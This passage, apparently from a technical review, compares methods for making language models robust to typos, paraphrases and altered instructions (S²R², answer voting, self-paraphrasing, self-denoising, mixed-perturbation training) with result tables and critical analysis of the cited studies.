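The comparison of S²R² with SMART, an earlier method that treats the output as a whole, uses a combined score in which lower is better. The difference in meaning between summaries of the original and altered articles counts for 80% of the score, the share of words changed for 10%, and the loss of overlap with the reference summary for 10%.

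| Model and test articles | SMART | S²R² |
|---|---|---|
| BART, news (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.182 | 0.197 |
| BART, news (XSum) | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| T5, biomedical (PubMed) | 0.556 | 0.236 |
| Mistral-7B, biomedical (PubMed) | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| BART trained on CNN/DailyMail, tested on PubMed | 0.333 | 0.194 |
| BART trained on XSum, tested on CNN/DailyMail | 0.339 | 0.270 |

S²R² did clearly better than SMART when the test articles came from a new dataset, but was level or slightly behind in three of the four other settings. The exception, T5, shows the danger of a score that gives consistency 90% of the weight. Under S²R², typing errors and deletions in the input changed only about 8% of the words in T5's summaries, yet overlap with the reference fell by 32%, compared with 5% under SMART. Li and colleagues suggest that some of this drop reflects valid rewording, but with so few words changed,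 rewording could explain little of it.

The transfer tests changed the dataset but kept the same kinds of alteration. The method also requires an extra pass through the model for each altered article during training. Li and colleagues call performance on unaltered articles competitive, but this claim can't be checked from their result tables, which give only relative losses.

### Voting over several wordings

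Some remedies change how answers are produced without changing the model. In the simplest method, software paraphrases the question, has the model answer every wording and returns the most common answer. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of five wordings correctly, independently of the others, the chance that most of its answers are right is 94%. If its chance is 40% for each wording, voting lowers that to 32%.

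Faghih and colleagues' results follow this pattern. On GSM8K, where most models were usually right, majority-vote accuracy was higher than average accuracy for all 13 models. On SimpleQA, where most were usually wrong, it was lower for 11 models and higher only for GPT-4.1. Even on GSM8K, majority-vote accuracy was higher than accuracy on the original wording for only one model, GPT-3.5, though faulty paraphrases may have lowered the vote's accuracy for the others. These figures count votes for "correct" and "incorrect", so voting on the answers themselves could be more accurate when the wrong answers differ.

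Voting needs no training data, so it isn't tied to one kind of change. But it can't restore information that a typing error has destroyed, such as a number whose digits were swapped. Voting also multiplies the computation for each answer by the number of wordings, and writing those wordings takes more. In Cao and colleagues' test on RobustAlpacaEval, voting raised the score on the worst wording, while training the model to reply similarly to different wordings hardly did. Hejabi and colleagues cite a 2025 method that disturbs the model's internal values during training as a substitute for paraphrases. It raised the worst-case win rate by only about 0.5% to 4%.

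### Self-paraphrasing

An alternative that takes less compute is to have the model write several paraphrases of the question and then give one answer based on all of them. Faghih and colleagues tested this on part of SimpleQA, using a single prompt for both steps.

| Before → after | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
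| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, which Faghih and colleagues present as a partial recovery of knowledge the models already had. A simpler explanation for most of these models is that they guessed more, even though the prompt included two instructions to admit when they didn't know. GPT-3.5 gave about nine additional wrong answers for each additional right one, and the share of its attempts that were right fell from 19% to 15%.

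The method worked best on GPT-4.1, whose correct answers rose by 2.4 points while its incorrect answers rose by only 0.2. GPT-4o instead attempted fewer questions but got a larger share of its attempts right. Users who can easily check answers may accept more guessing, but the method made five of the seven models worse for anyone who relies on a model to decline questions it can't answer correctly.

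The test also doesn't show whether self-paraphrasing makes answers more consistent. That would require applying it to several wordings of each question and comparing the results. Self-paraphrasing takes extra computation because the model has to write paraphrases for every question it answers.

### Repairing a damaged instruction

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues at Imperial College London studied changes to the instruction that accompanies every item in a task in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025). They searched for character edits and word replacements that worsened performance, using TextFooler to find the word replacements. They then tested six remedies on Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, using three classification tasks with six instructions each.

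In *self-denoising*, the model first uses a few examples as a guide to rewrite the instruction and undo the damage. The researchers also tried repeating this step up to five times, and trained a version on 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts. *Perplexity smoothing* replaces important words with ones that make the instruction more predictable. The remaining two remedies were taking a vote over several rewritten instructions and training the model to align its internal vectors for damaged and clean instructions.

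| Performance drop rate | Character edits | Word replacements |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Perplexity smoothing | 11.0% | 18.2% |
| Voting over instructions | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Aligning internal vectors | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Self-denoising, once | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| Self-denoising, repeated | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Self-denoising, trained and repeated | 3.0% | 7.2% |

Self-denoising without training removed about four-fifths of the loss from character edits but only a quarter of the loss from word replacements. The intended word is usually easier to recover from a misspelling than from a wrong synonym. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler often changes the meaning of a text, so some of the instructions it altered may no longer have described the original task.

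Training made the model better at repairing word replacements but worse at repairing character edits. The training pairs came from AdvGLUE and PromptBench, two collections of attacks similar to those in the test, so the experiment didn't test unfamiliar kinds of change. Agrawal and colleagues leave full paraphrases to later work.

All the remedies had a negligible effect on accuracy with clean instructions, but some require more computation than others. A company that uses one fixed instruction needs to repair it only once, while voting requires several runs for every item. If users write their own instructions, self-denoising adds at least one run per request. The drop rate is based on average accuracy, so it doesn't measure how many individual items became reliable.

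### From one kind of change to another

*Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training a model on one kind of change helps it with others. The model had to judge whether a table of facts supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers took RoBERTa, an older language model already trained on this task, and trained it further on either 500 statements with one kind of change or 500 for each of five kinds.

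| Accuracy after training on | Unaltered | Character errors | Paraphrases | Negation | Numbers | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altered statements | 72.7% | 57.3% | 67.1% | 46.9% | 67.2% | 70.2% |
| Character errors | 75.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 43.7% | 64.3% | 66.0% |
| Paraphrases | 73.6% | 58.3% | 66.8% | 40.8% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Numbers | 62.1% | 47.3% | 57.6% | 49.6% | 85.4% | 83.0% |
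| All five kinds | 72.6% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% | 82.0% | 80.5% |

In the paper's examples, character errors and paraphrases keep the label, while the other three kinds of change alter it. Training on character errors slightly improved accuracy on paraphrases but reduced it on all three kinds that alter the label. Training on number changes raised accuracy on number and place changes, but lowered it by about ten points on character errors, paraphrases and unaltered statements. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar conflict in image classifiers, where ignoring small changes made the models miss changes that mattered.

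Mixing all the kinds of alteration, as Gupta and colleagues recommend, didn't improve instance-wise robustness. It raised accuracy on altered statements by an average of 8.5 points with almost no loss on unaltered ones, but the entire gain came from alterations that change the correct answer. Accuracy on paraphrases and on statements with character errors fell slightly.

They also tried prompts that describe one kind of change and include worked examples of it. With a prompt about character errors, GPT-3.5 averaged 67.1% over all five kinds, compared with 57.6% without examples. Worked examples of unaltered statements alone raised the average to 64.2%, and none of the prompts about the other four kinds did better than that.
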